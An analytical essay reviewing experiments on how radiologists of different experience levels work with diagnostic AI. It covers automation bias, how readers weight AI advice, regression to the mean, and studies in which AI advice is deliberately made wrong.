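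The row for the AI alone is harder to reconcile with Kasparov's view, because the comparison shows the opposite of what he would predict. General radiologists working with the AI found about eight fewer cancers than it would have found by itself and recalled more women for further tests (6.89% against 6.25%), so on balance their changes to its answers made both results worse. The breast specialists found about 12 more cancers than the AI and had a lower recall rate.

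The differences are small, though, and comparing the two groups was not the researchers' main aim. CancerNetwork's *AI-Assisted Mammography Screenings Show Preliminary Detection Improvement* lists the analysis of general radiologists among the secondary end points. The count probably also favours the breast specialists, because their decisions determined which women had further tests. A cancer that they dismissed and somebody else flagged may not have been diagnosed yet. The researchers plan to link their data to the national cancer register, which should show how many such cancers there were.

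Non-specialists did better in a much larger American study. *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance* (McCabe, Louis and colleagues, 2025) compared 577,742 mammograms from before and after five community practices adopted an AI workflow. The 60 general radiologists found 3.76 cancers per 1,000 examinations before the change and 4.99 after it. The 35 breast specialists found 4.47 before the change and 4.76 with AI, the latter figure reported by Hall (2026) in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*. The difference between the two groups' rates with AI was not statistically significant.

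The general radiologists in that study had a median of 19 years of experience and the specialists 11, so the study comes close to comparing long practice with specialist training. But if the AI flagged an examination as suspicious and the general radiologist had not recalled the woman, a breast imaging expert also reviewed the images. These experts may therefore have found some of the extra cancers. The researchers also compared two periods instead of assigning the AI at random, and the lead author works for DeepHealth, which sells the system.

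### Yu and colleagues' study of 140 radiologists

Most of these experiments have too few readers to show how much radiologists of the same rank differ from one another. Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Nature Medicine*, analyzed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. They used data from an earlier experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

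The radiologists assessed 15 findings, such as fluid around the lung or an enlarged heart, and gave each a probability between 0 and 100. For half of their readings, they also saw the AI's 15 probabilities. The reference standard was the average opinion of five chest radiologists with at least ten years of experience. If those five gave an enlarged heart an average probability of 95 and a participant gave it 80, the participant's error was 15 points. Yu and colleagues measured the benefit of AI as the reduction in a radiologist's average error.

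The benefit of AI varied widely among radiologists. After the researchers corrected for chance variation, individual results ranged from an improvement of 1.4 points to a decline of 1.3. For comparison, errors without AI averaged between 6 and 14 points. The half of the group that responded better to AI improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36. A hospital would want to know in advance which radiologists would respond better.

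Yu and colleagues tried to predict who would gain from AI using three facts about each radiologist: whether they had more than the median six years of experience, whether they specialised in the chest, and whether they had used AI tools before. According to *Reporting Summary* (Rajpurkar, 2024), a form that accompanies the paper, the 136 radiologists who answered the survey had between 1 and 45 years of experience, 35 were chest specialists and 73 had used AI. None of the three facts predicted who would gain, and neither did a model that combined them. The radiologists it predicted would benefit more gained 0.07 points, and those it predicted would benefit less gained 0.09.

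Skill did not reliably predict the effect of AI either. Radiologists who made larger errors without AI did not reliably gain or lose more from it than their more accurate colleagues.

These results do not rule out a modest effect of experience. The confidence intervals around those two averages extend about 0.3 points either way, which is wide compared with the gains themselves. The average gain was also close to zero, so the experiment is weak evidence about which radiologists would gain most from AI that helped a lot.

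### Regression to the mean

The finding about skill depends on guarding against regression to the mean. A reader's score on a set of scans reflects luck as well as skill, because a reader may guess correctly on a doubtful shadow or lose concentration and miss an obvious one. A group picked for low scores will include a disproportionate number of unlucky readers. When they read again, their luck will on average be ordinary, so their scores rise even if nothing else has changed. Readers picked for high scores tend to fall back for the same reason. In an experiment on AI, this can make it look as though the software has helped the weak readers and held back the strong ones.

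Suppose two junior radiologists have a true accuracy of 70% and two seniors 80%, and AI adds five percentage points for all four. Luck raises or lowers each unassisted score by six points but, to keep the arithmetic simple, doesn't affect the scores with AI.

| Reader | Alone, first 100 scans | With AI | Apparent gain | Alone, another 100 scans | Gain using those scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
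| A (junior) | 64 | 75 | +11 | 76 | −1 |
| B (junior) | 76 | 75 | −1 | 64 | +11 |
| C (senior) | 74 | 85 | +11 | 74 | +11 |
| D (senior) | 86 | 85 | −1 | 86 | −1 |

A researcher who sorts the readers by their first scores will call A and C weak, and B and D strong. The weak readers will then appear to gain 11 points each and the strong readers to lose one point each, although AI helped everyone equally. The researcher can avoid this error by using the first 100 scans only for sorting and calculating the gain from the other 100. Both groups then gain five points on average.

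The algebra shows where the error enters. Let *u* be a reader's true error rate alone, *a* the true error rate with AI, and *e* the luck in the measured error rate alone. The measured baseline is *u* + *e*, and the measured gain is *u* + *e* − *a*. The same *e* appears in both, so they rise and fall together. If a researcher fits a straight line that predicts gain from baseline, its slope is

slope = [Cov(*u* − *a*, *u*) + Var(*e*)] / [Var(*u*) + Var(*e*)].

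Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. If AI helps everyone equally, the covariance is zero and the slope should be zero too, but it is instead Var(*e*) / (Var(*u*) + Var(*e*)), which is positive whenever luck plays any part. In the example, Var(*u*) is 25 and Var(*e*) is 36, so the false slope is 36/61, or 0.59.

Measuring the baseline and the gain on separate scans removes Var(*e*) from the top of the fraction. It remains at the bottom, where it makes any real slope look too shallow, so Yu and colleagues applied a further correction. They also ran the naive calculation, which uses the same cases for both measurements, and got a highly significant slope of 0.357. Taken at face value, that slope would mean that a radiologist whose error was ten points larger than a colleague's would gain about 3.6 points more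 from AI. With separate cases, the slope was no longer distinguishable from zero.

### Which of the other studies are exposed

This problem affects studies that sort readers by their scores, but not studies that sort them by rank, years or specialism, because luck on a set of scans doesn't change any of those. In the example, the two juniors gain five points on average and so do the two seniors, even if the researcher uses only the first 100 scans. Regression to the mean therefore doesn't explain the results of Zhang and colleagues, who defined junior and senior in advance, or the differences between ranks in Singapore and between specialists and generalists in AI-STREAM.

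*Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model* (2025) looks more vulnerable to chance. It tested two radiologists, one with 26 years of experience and one with 15, and only the more experienced one improved significantly with AI. The other had scored higher alone, and the paper suggests a "ceiling effect", meaning that a good reader has little room to improve. If the baseline and the gain came from the same scans, luck could have produced this pattern without any ceiling. The result also fits poorly with the view that juniors gain most.

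Very small groups are a separate problem, which sorting by rank does not fix. If a study recruited only A and D from the example, the junior would appear to gain 11 points and the senior to lose one, while a study with only B and C would show the reverse. The field has many results from one junior and one senior, and they are nearly worthless on this question.

The simplest explanation for juniors' gains in the rank-based studies is that they have more to learn from the AI. A reader who misses 40% of cancers can improve by more percentage points than one who misses 20%. Yu and colleagues may have found no such pattern because their less experienced half consisted of radiologists with up to six years of practice, whereas the "juniors" in other studies include residents, interns and emergency physicians. Their AI also gave only probabilities and marked nothing on the image, which may be least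 useful to someone who doesn't know where to look. The two sets of results are compatible if AI helps people still learning to read scans more than it helps qualified radiologists, and if further years of practice make little difference to how much qualified radiologists gain.

### The largest gain and the best final accuracy

Yu and colleagues also found that AI mostly preserved the order in which radiologists rank. The group with the smallest errors without AI had an average error of about 8 points with it, and the group with the largest had about 15. When the researchers grouped radiologists by AUC instead, the group with the lowest AUC without AI reached 0.77 with it, and the group with the highest reached 0.92. Here too, they used separate cases to measure performance with and without AI, so shared luck cannot explain the link. A radiologist's error without AI predicted their error with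 it across all findings combined and on 12 of the 15 individually.

Most studies that group readers by seniority found that seniors kept some advantage over juniors who used AI. Zhang and colleagues found that, after adjusting for scan type, juniors with AI remained less accurate than seniors with AI. In the Singapore study, consultants working alone had higher sensitivity than either group of residents working with AI. *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* (2026) tested five clinicians. AI raised the average AUC of the three juniors, two of whom were emergency physicians, from 0.735 to 0.818, but both senior radiologists scored above 0.86 without it. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025), the single senior was better than the single junior at clearing healthy patients, both with and without AI. The main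 exception is McCabe and colleagues' study, where generalists and specialists ended up performing equally well, but specialists were part of the workflow.

A hospital that can afford the software for only one shift should choose the shift whose accuracy would improve most, which may well be the one staffed by residents. But the person who supervises the AI and signs the report should be the reader who is most accurate when using it. The experiments suggest that this is the more skilled reader, usually the more senior one. Kasparov's remark is about choosing a partner for the machine, so the finding that juniors gain most doesn't support it.

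If less skilled radiologists had simply adopted the AI's answers, they would all have matched its accuracy. In Yu and colleagues' data, the differences between them largely remained, so the weaker radiologists must have kept a good deal of their own judgement, unlike the undemanding partners Kasparov imagines. Radiologists also could not reliably tell good advice from bad, since the AI's largest errors made their own answers much worse.

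All 140 participants were radiologists, however, so the study's results can't be extended to nurses by treating them as radiologists with zero years of experience. A nurse has more room to improve than any of the participants, but may also lack the skill to use the help. That possibility is worth taking seriously because, according to AuntMinnie, the language model in Schramm and colleagues' brain MRI experiment was more accurate when more experienced readers supplied its input. With such a tool, an inexperienced user may start with worse advice than an expert would get.

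## How radiologists weigh AI predictions against their own reading

Yu and colleagues measured how much AI changed radiologists' accuracy, but not how each radiologist combined the AI's prediction with their own reading. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, tried to measure this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They conclude that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and also wrongly treated them as independent evidence, even though the predictions were based on the same image the radiologists had read.

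### The experiment

The researchers recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and showed them chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's health system. The radiologists saw the X-rays either alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. The AI was CheXpert, a Stanford research model from 2019 that was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and uses only the image.

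No single arrangement could rule out every source of error, so the researchers used three:

| Design | Radiologists | What each one read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 patients, 15 under each of the four conditions | No radiologist reads the same patient with and without AI |
| 2 | 33 | 60 patients, each under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart | Radiologists may remember a patient |
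| 3 | 35 | 50 patients without AI, then the same 50 with it | A second look may help even without AI |

The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a whitening of the lung that may be fluid, pus or blood) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The radiologists gave a probability for each finding and said whether to follow it up. The five chest specialists who set the reference standard worked at Mount Sinai Hospital. Yu and colleagues compared each radiologist's probability with the panel's average, but this analysis counts a finding as present if that average was above 50% and as absent otherwise. A radiologist who gave 80% to a finding that the panel judged present therefore has an error of 0.2.

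The participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read these X-rays for patient care. A $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The participants therefore seem to have worked about as carefully as radiologists normally do.

### What the AI and the clinical history changed

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, which was better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own reading would have reached 0.88, better than 86% of the radiologists. The AI's predictions could therefore have helped most participants, whose own readings still added information that the predictions lacked.

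When radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their probability estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. But their average error, which was 0.226 with the X-ray alone, did not fall. The AI's estimated effect was an increase of 0.003 (standard error 0.004), and reading took about 4% longer. Clinical history did reduce the average error, by 4.0%.

The average effect of AI predictions on radiologists' accuracy was close to zero because gains in some cases cancelled losses in others. Radiologists made smaller errors with the AI's prediction when it put the probability of a finding below 20%, but they did worse with it when the predicted probability was in the middle of the range.

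Agarwal and colleagues also sorted cases by the radiologist's unaided probability. AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. I give this pattern less weight than the one for the AI's own confidence, because they appear to have used the unaided reading both to sort the cases and as the comparison, so regression to the mean could explain some of it. Sorting by the AI's confidence avoids this problem because its prediction for an X-ray stays the same.

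### The weight on each source of evidence

To describe how radiologists combined the two sources, the researchers used odds instead of probabilities. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The AI's evidence also takes the form of odds: evidence of 9 to 1 means that its output is nine times as common among patients who have the finding as among those who don't. If the two sources are independent, an ideal reader multiplies the odds together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to put a weight on each source:

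log-odds after advice = *b* × log(AI evidence) + *d* × own log-odds.

An ideal reader has *b* = *d* = 1, provided "AI evidence" means only what the AI adds to what the reader already knows. The researchers call it automation neglect when *b* is smaller than *d* and automation bias when *b* is larger.

They estimated the weights from 11,420 pairs of assessments by 68 radiologists. In each pair, the same radiologist judged the same finding in the same patient, once with AI and once without. The best-fitting model had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence less than a third of the weight they gave their own.

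Suppose that a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 10% and the AI then supplies independent evidence of 9 to 1 in favour. An ideal reader would multiply the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 9 to 1 and get even odds, or 50%. Under the estimated weights, the log-odds are 0.26 × 2.20 − 0.88 × 2.20 = −1.36, which is a probability of about 20%, so the radiologist moves only a quarter of the way from 10% to 50%.

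### Why double counting does more damage than underweighting

On average, seeing the AI's prediction can't make a radiologist worse off if their only fault is to underweight it. In the same example, with *d* = 1 (the radiologist uses their own evidence correctly) and *b* = 0.26, the radiologist moves from 10% to 16%, whereas an ideal reader would move to 50%. If the hospital follows up every finding above 15%, the AI changes the radiologist's decision, as it would an ideal reader's. If the threshold is 33%, the radiologist still decides not to follow up, as they would have without the AI. At any threshold, the radiologist may miss some useful changes but never makes one that an ideal reader would not make.

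The proof requires *d* to be exactly 1. With *d* = 0.88, a radiologist who starts with an estimate of 5% and gets no useful evidence from the AI moves to about 7%, because they give less than full weight to their own evidence. This can change a decision for the worse, but the shift is small.

Signal dependence neglect can do harm even when *d* is 1. A radiologist makes this error by treating the AI's assessment as separate evidence when it rests partly on the same image features as their own. Suppose that 15% of patients have a certain finding, and that both the radiologist and the AI detect a faint shadow and put the probability at 30%. If both relied on exactly the same features, the AI's assessment adds nothing, and the right probability is still 30%. But a radiologist who treats the two assessments as independent will raise the probability from 15% twice, once for each assessment. The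 result is 51% with full weight on both, or 37% with the estimated weights.

That difference can change whether the patient gets a follow-up. The researchers estimated from the participants' follow-up decisions that the median radiologist treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed finding, which makes follow-up worthwhile when the probability of a finding is above one third. In this example, the radiologist would not have ordered a follow-up for the shadow without the AI, but now orders one that the evidence does not justify.

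Double counting can even push a radiologist in the wrong direction. If the AI usually gives 60% for such a shadow in patients who have the finding, then 30% is a reason for doubt, but a radiologist who compares it only with the usual 15% takes it as support.

The data show signs of this. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than they did without it, whereas the researchers' ideal reader would have lowered them. Of the models they compared, only the one with double counting reproduced this increase. They also sorted the unaided assessments by what double counting should do to each:

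| Predicted effect of double counting | Share of assessments | Observed change in error with AI | Change for an ideal reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

A simpler explanation might be that radiologists just moved their estimates part of the way towards the AI's prediction. In the first design, those predictions averaged about 31%, while the panel judged the two main findings present only about 15% of the time, so this habit would also have led radiologists to raise their probabilities too often. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood what the AI's predictions meant.

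The evidence for underweighting is weaker than the evidence for double counting. Radiologists differ in what they mean by "10%", so the researchers repeated the estimates after converting each radiologist's stated probabilities to match how often the panel had found disease. The weights were then 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading, which gives little sign that radiologists neglect the AI. With these weights, the radiologist in the first example, where the sources are independent, would end up at 48% instead of 20%. The model with double counting still fitted better than its rivals, although all the models fitted the converted data much worse than the original data. The researchers had not registered these model tests in advance.

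### The professor who challenges the machine

On the main estimates, the radiologists showed automation neglect, meaning they trusted the AI less than they should have, even though it was more accurate than most of them. Only 16% said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate, so open hostility to it was not the main reason.

But the estimates describe radiologists in general. The researchers found that the weights varied from person to person and that 48% of participants improved with AI on the two main findings, but they did not report the weights by seniority. Yu and colleagues had already found that experience did not predict who benefited. These results don't show that professors neglect the AI more than recently qualified radiologists do, and no nurses took part.

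Kasparov's remedy, a partner who interferes less, would correct the underweighting of the AI but not the double-counting. Giving the AI more weight brings the radiologist who started at 10% closer to the ideal answer. But in the example of the shadow, where the AI's answer added nothing, raising *b* from 0.26 to 1 moves the final probability from 37% to 54%, further from the correct 30%. The useful skill is judging what the AI could have detected that the reader has not already taken into account, and I don't see why someone who knows less about the image would find that easier.

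The results on clinical history are a better argument for the nurse. What a patient says doesn't come from the X-ray, so it overlaps less with the AI's evidence than a second opinion on the same image does. In the experiment, history was about as useful with AI as without it. A nurse who contributed the history and left the image to others might add information and have little to double-count. However, the radiologists in the experiment received the same kind of information in writing, so the hospital may need only the nurse's notes.

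### Radiologists who know how accurate they are

Kasparov also values self-knowledge in a partner, who should understand that they need to add only a little. Martin (2026) tested a similar idea in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, using the data from all 227 radiologists. He converted each probability into a yes-or-no answer and a level of confidence in it. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time is well calibrated if their average confidence is also 90%, but overconfident if it is 97%. When calculating the gain for one patient, he measured the radiologist's accuracy and calibration on other patients to limit regression to the mean.

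Across 15 findings, most of them absent in most patients, radiologists' average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 percentage points more from AI (p = 0.026). Among radiologists of similar calibration, those one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.69 points less (p = 0.005). On these figures, the person who gains most is less accurate than their colleagues and knows it, rather like the nurse Kasparov describes.

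It would be hard to hire radiologists on the basis of calibration. Agarwal and colleagues cite the result as showing that better-calibrated radiologists gain more, but this holds only among radiologists of equal accuracy. Calibration alone did not significantly predict the gain (p = 0.96). From Martin's coefficients, I estimate a correlation of about 0.7 between accuracy and calibration, so the well-calibrated radiologists were mostly the accurate ones, who had less to gain. Calibration might help a hospital choose between two equally accurate candidates, but it is not a reason to prefer a less accurate one, because the radiologist who gains the most may not end up the most accurate.

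The finding is also fragile. The link with calibration was not statistically significant in the first design alone, in a subsample of 140 radiologists, or with two other ways of measuring calibration. It narrowly missed significance when every radiologist was weighted equally (p = 0.054). Martin did not preregister the analysis, and he co-wrote the earlier study whose result he was checking, in which people judged ages from photographs.

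### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

If radiologists combine the two sources badly, a hospital might do better to keep the sources apart. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if a rule used the AI's prediction to send each case to the AI alone, to a radiologist without AI, or to a radiologist with it. The rule minimises

(dollar cost of a missed finding × expected loss from wrong decisions) + cost of the radiologist's time.

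The expected loss counts a false alarm as a fraction of a missed finding. The AI costs nothing to run. A radiologist costs $10 per patient, roughly what the researchers paid. This cost is the same with or without AI, since AI hardly changed the reading time. Nobody knows the right dollar cost of a missed finding, so the researchers tried a wide range of values.

For airspace opacity, the AI decides almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100, because paying a radiologist is then rarely worthwhile. As the cost rises, radiologists read more cases, but even at very high costs they are involved in only 51%, mostly working without the AI. The AI handles the rest because radiologists would do no better on them, even with its help. A radiologist reading every case unaided takes 2.8 minutes per patient. By comparison, the most accurate division of cases leads to fewer costly errors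 and saves about $4.90 of the $10.

The result follows from the pattern of errors. When the AI gives a very low probability, its prediction helps radiologists, but the AI does better alone. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists do better than it does, and seeing its prediction makes them do worse. With an ideal reader, many more cases above $100 would go to a radiologist with AI, and at $10,000 the AI alone would decide only the 21% of cases in which the radiologist would have agreed with it anyway.

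The calculation suggests that for most cases nobody should work alongside the AI, whereas Kasparov's question assumes that somebody should. The hospital would still need someone to read the cases in which the AI is uncertain, and they would do so without its help. That job requires skill at reading X-rays, which favours the professor.

The savings would probably be smaller in practice. The calculation handles one finding at a time, but a chest X-ray may show many. If the AI rules out airspace opacity, a radiologist still has to look for a broken rib, so the hospital saves little of the radiologist's time. The researchers also assume that radiologists would read as they did in the experiment. Radiologists who know they are getting only doubtful cases might become more suspicious of all of them.

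### When a panel of specialists decides what is right

Every result from this experiment depends on the five specialists at Mount Sinai. The researchers had good reasons to use a panel, since many chest findings have no definitive test. An enlarged heart, for example, can only be confirmed by imaging, surgery or an autopsy. Where better tests exist, doctors order them mainly for patients they already suspect of having the disease, so the patients with test results are not typical. Averaging five opinions also removes much of the specialists' individual error.

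But a panel can favour senior readers who share its habits, and averaging can't remove an error that all five members make. If an AI detects a disease too faint for any specialist to see, the panel will count the finding as an error and a professor's dismissal of it as correct. The bias could also run against the experts, since a participant who noticed something the panel had missed would lose marks for it.

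Agarwal and colleagues repeated their analysis with other standards, including the average opinion of the other participants. The table shows the effect of giving radiologists AI or clinical history on its own, with standard errors of 0.003 to 0.004:

| Reference standard | Radiologists less accurate than the AI | Change in error with AI | Change in error with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, present above 50% (main analysis) | 78% | +0.003 | −0.009 |
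| Panel, present above 30% | 78% | −0.001 | −0.011 |
| Panel's average probability | not reported | −0.006 | −0.007 |
| Panel, clear cases only | 61% | +0.007 | −0.004 |
| Other participants, with history | 43% | +0.008 | −0.014 |
| Other participants, X-ray only | 48% | +0.019 | +0.003 |

The AI beat 78% of radiologists if the panel's judgments are the standard, but it is about average if the standard is the judgments of the participants' colleagues. In that case, Kasparov's premise of a powerful machine fails for this experiment, and automating half of the cases looks less attractive. The panel and the participants could disagree widely. Going by each group's average opinion, the panel judged 19% of the patients abnormal overall, while the participants judged 51% abnormal.

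The finding that AI has no large benefit is more certain. Its effect ranges from a 3% reduction in error to a 9% increase, depending on the standard.

The benefit of clinical history is uncertain because the panel had read the patients' histories too. Participants who read the same notes may have agreed with the panel partly for that reason. The benefit disappears when the standard is set by participants who saw only the X-ray. I still think history probably helps, since a diagnosis that takes account of a persistent cough should usually be nearer the truth than one that doesn't, but the 4.0% is not a clean measure of how much.

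### An old algorithm and brief training

CheXpert was seven years old by the time of the 2026 paper, and hospitals can now buy systems that do much more. A more accurate AI would presumably take over a larger share of the cases, but it is harder to guess whether radiologists would weigh its advice any better. A system that marks the suspicious region might make it easier to see when the AI has relied on the same shadow as the reader, which a percentage alone doesn't show. The researchers caution that their advice to keep people and AI apart may not apply to generative AI, the kind of system that drafts reports.

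The participants also had little time to become familiar with the AI. They read instructions, watched a video, looked at fifty example X-rays with the AI's predictions and answered comprehension questions. About 60% had used AI for radiology before, but learning when a particular system tends to be wrong may take months of use. The researchers suggest further study of training and longer experience.

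Radiologists change how they treat an AI over time. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced an approved AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. At first they rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned when the AI was right, or only become less willing to overrule it. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment might have given CheXpert much more weight if they had worked with it for two years.

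## Experiments in which the AI is deliberately wrong

When an AI is usually right, it is hard to distinguish readers who judge its answers well from readers who copy them. Suppose the AI gets 95 of 100 scans right. A reader who accepts every answer scores 95. Another reader who corrects three of the AI's five mistakes but wrongly changes three of its right answers also scores 95. The two readers differ most on the five scans that the AI got wrong, but five scans are too few to assess a reader. At this error rate, a researcher would have to show each reader 240 scans to include 12 of the AI's mistakes.

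Researchers get round this by planting errors. Some invent wrong advice, and others fill the test with scans on which a real product went wrong. Both methods can measure automation bias, the tendency to give machine advice too much weight. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) uses the field's standard division of these mistakes into commission errors, which are abandoning a correct judgement because of a wrong cue from the machine, and omission errors, which are missing something the machine failed to flag. A professor who challenges the machine as much as Kasparov expects should make few errors of either kind.

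### An invented AI for mammograms

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (*Radiology*, 2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with the help of a fake AI whose suggestions the researchers had chosen themselves. The program looked realistic. Images released with *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA, show it loading a mammogram, appearing to evaluate it and displaying a heat map.

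The program's first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct grades when the advice was right | Correct grades when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The middle column matters as much for Kasparov's claim as the better-known last column. When the advice was right, a wrong grade meant the reader had departed from it. Very experienced readers did this on about 18% of these mammograms and inexperienced readers on about 20%. The senior readers therefore departed from good advice no more often than the juniors did, and they graded correctly despite bad advice more than twice as often.

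If these rates hold for the 40 mammograms in the second set, of which the invented AI graded 28 correctly, the inexperienced readers would have graded about 25 correctly, the moderately experienced 26 and the very experienced between 28 and 29. Only the very experienced group would have done better by overriding the AI than by accepting all its grades, and only slightly.

Experience mattered especially when the program suggested a higher grade of suspicion than was correct. On the researchers' measure of bias, the inexperienced readers averaged 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2. In a clinic, following such advice would mean extra tests for healthy women.

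Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers in Dratsch's experiment did not compare these results with how the radiologists read without AI. Some of the readers who gave a wrong grade after wrong advice would have given it anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), an experiment with family doctors, shows how large this share can be. The doctors' diagnosis matched the AI's wrong suggestion 57% of the time when they saw it and 40% of the time when it was hidden from them. The bad advice in Dratsch's experiment therefore probably had a smaller effect than the fall from 80% to 20% suggests.

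### Radiologists who marked the AI down and followed it anyway

Kasparov gives a psychological explanation for the professor's behaviour, which is that a star of the profession will not accept a machine's judgement. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) came close to testing this. The researchers gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a short clinical description and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that an AI had produced them and others that an experienced radiologist had. Each participant received six correct suggestions and two wrong ones.

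The radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from AI, while the other doctors' ratings did not differ significantly. But the label had no significant effect on the accuracy of either group's diagnoses, and the radiologists still followed the AI's advice despite rating it lower.

In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026), only 2 of 65 radiologists said they trusted a tool for detecting brain bleeds when it conflicted with their first impression, while half trusted it when it agreed with them. If Gaube's radiologists are a guide, conflicting advice influences a larger share than that, which is a reason for caution about what radiologists say in surveys.

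Gaube and colleagues also counted how many doctors each pair of wrong suggestions had misled:

| Diagnoses on the two X-rays with wrong advice | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| One right | 44.2% | 41.0% |
| Both right | 28.3% | 17.3% |

On these figures, radiologists diagnosed about 50% of the X-rays correctly despite wrong advice, and the other doctors about 38%. With right advice, both groups did roughly 40 percentage points better, so the radiologists were still more accurate. Radiologists with more years of experience were more accurate overall, but neither experience nor anything else the researchers measured predicted who would be misled by wrong advice. Each doctor received wrong advice on only two cases, which gave the researchers little data for finding a predictor.

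The bad advice was especially harmful on two X-rays where the disease was in a well-known blind spot, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lung. When the suggested diagnosis already seems to fit, a reader has to know about these places to check them. Specialist training teaches this, but many of the radiologists evidently didn't use what they had learned.

### False alarms and missed disease from real products

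More recent experiments have used real errors made by commercial software. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested nine radiologists on 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries, with and without a tool that marks aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst). On ten of the scans, the tool had marked something that was not an aneurysm, usually a normal loop or branch of an artery. Three of the nine were residents with a year or less in brain imaging, three were qualified radiologists and three were neuroradiologists.

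Without the AI, the residents were certain in 19 of their 30 readings that these harmless spots were not aneurysms. With the AI's false marks, they were certain in only seven. The qualified radiologists' count fell from 18 to 14, which may be chance, and the neuroradiologists' count stayed at 19. The residents' doubts also led them to recommend more follow-up MRIs, 21 with the false marks and nine without.

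Yet the residents also gained the most from the same tool. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The neuroradiologists had little to gain and lost nothing. The residents would therefore rank as the tool's best or worst users depending on whether one counted only missed aneurysms or only false alarms.

Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of patients in ordinary practice have an aneurysm. At that rate, only about one in ten of such a tool's flags would be correct. (They say one in nine, but they appear to have divided the true flags by the false ones instead of by all flags.) A supervisor who can confidently dismiss a false flag would be useful many times a day.

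The gap between juniors and seniors was smaller in an experiment from Milan, carried out in 2024 and published in 2026. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues secretly moved 30% of an AI's grades for 200 mammograms by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, when the AI's grade was shown first, the altered grades misled the two least experienced breast radiologists in 41.7% of cases and the two most experienced in 30.0%. That works out at 25 of 60 readings against 18 of 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

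In all these experiments, a reader counts as safe if the grade or diagnosis is right. That may be too generous, because a supervisor can grade an image correctly and still follow the AI's mistake when deciding what to do for the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation with residents, misleading risk estimates affected the residents' recommendations more than their grades. In 19.4% of the cases that residents graded correctly despite a misleading estimate, they still changed the patient's management to fit it.

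#### When the AI says nothing

An expert can check a false mark and recognise a harmless loop of artery, but no mark draws attention to a tumour that the AI has missed. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied both kinds of error with ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy women whom it wrongly flagged.

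Working alone, the median reader caught 71% of the cancers that the AI would miss, or ten out of 14. With the AI, the median was 39%, or between five and six. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that long experience protects a supervisor, because these readers knew enough to catch most of the cancers the AI missed, yet with its help they failed to catch nearly half of those they would have found alone. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these mammograms when readers had the AI, 0.44 instead of 0.47, so part of the problem may be that they searched less.

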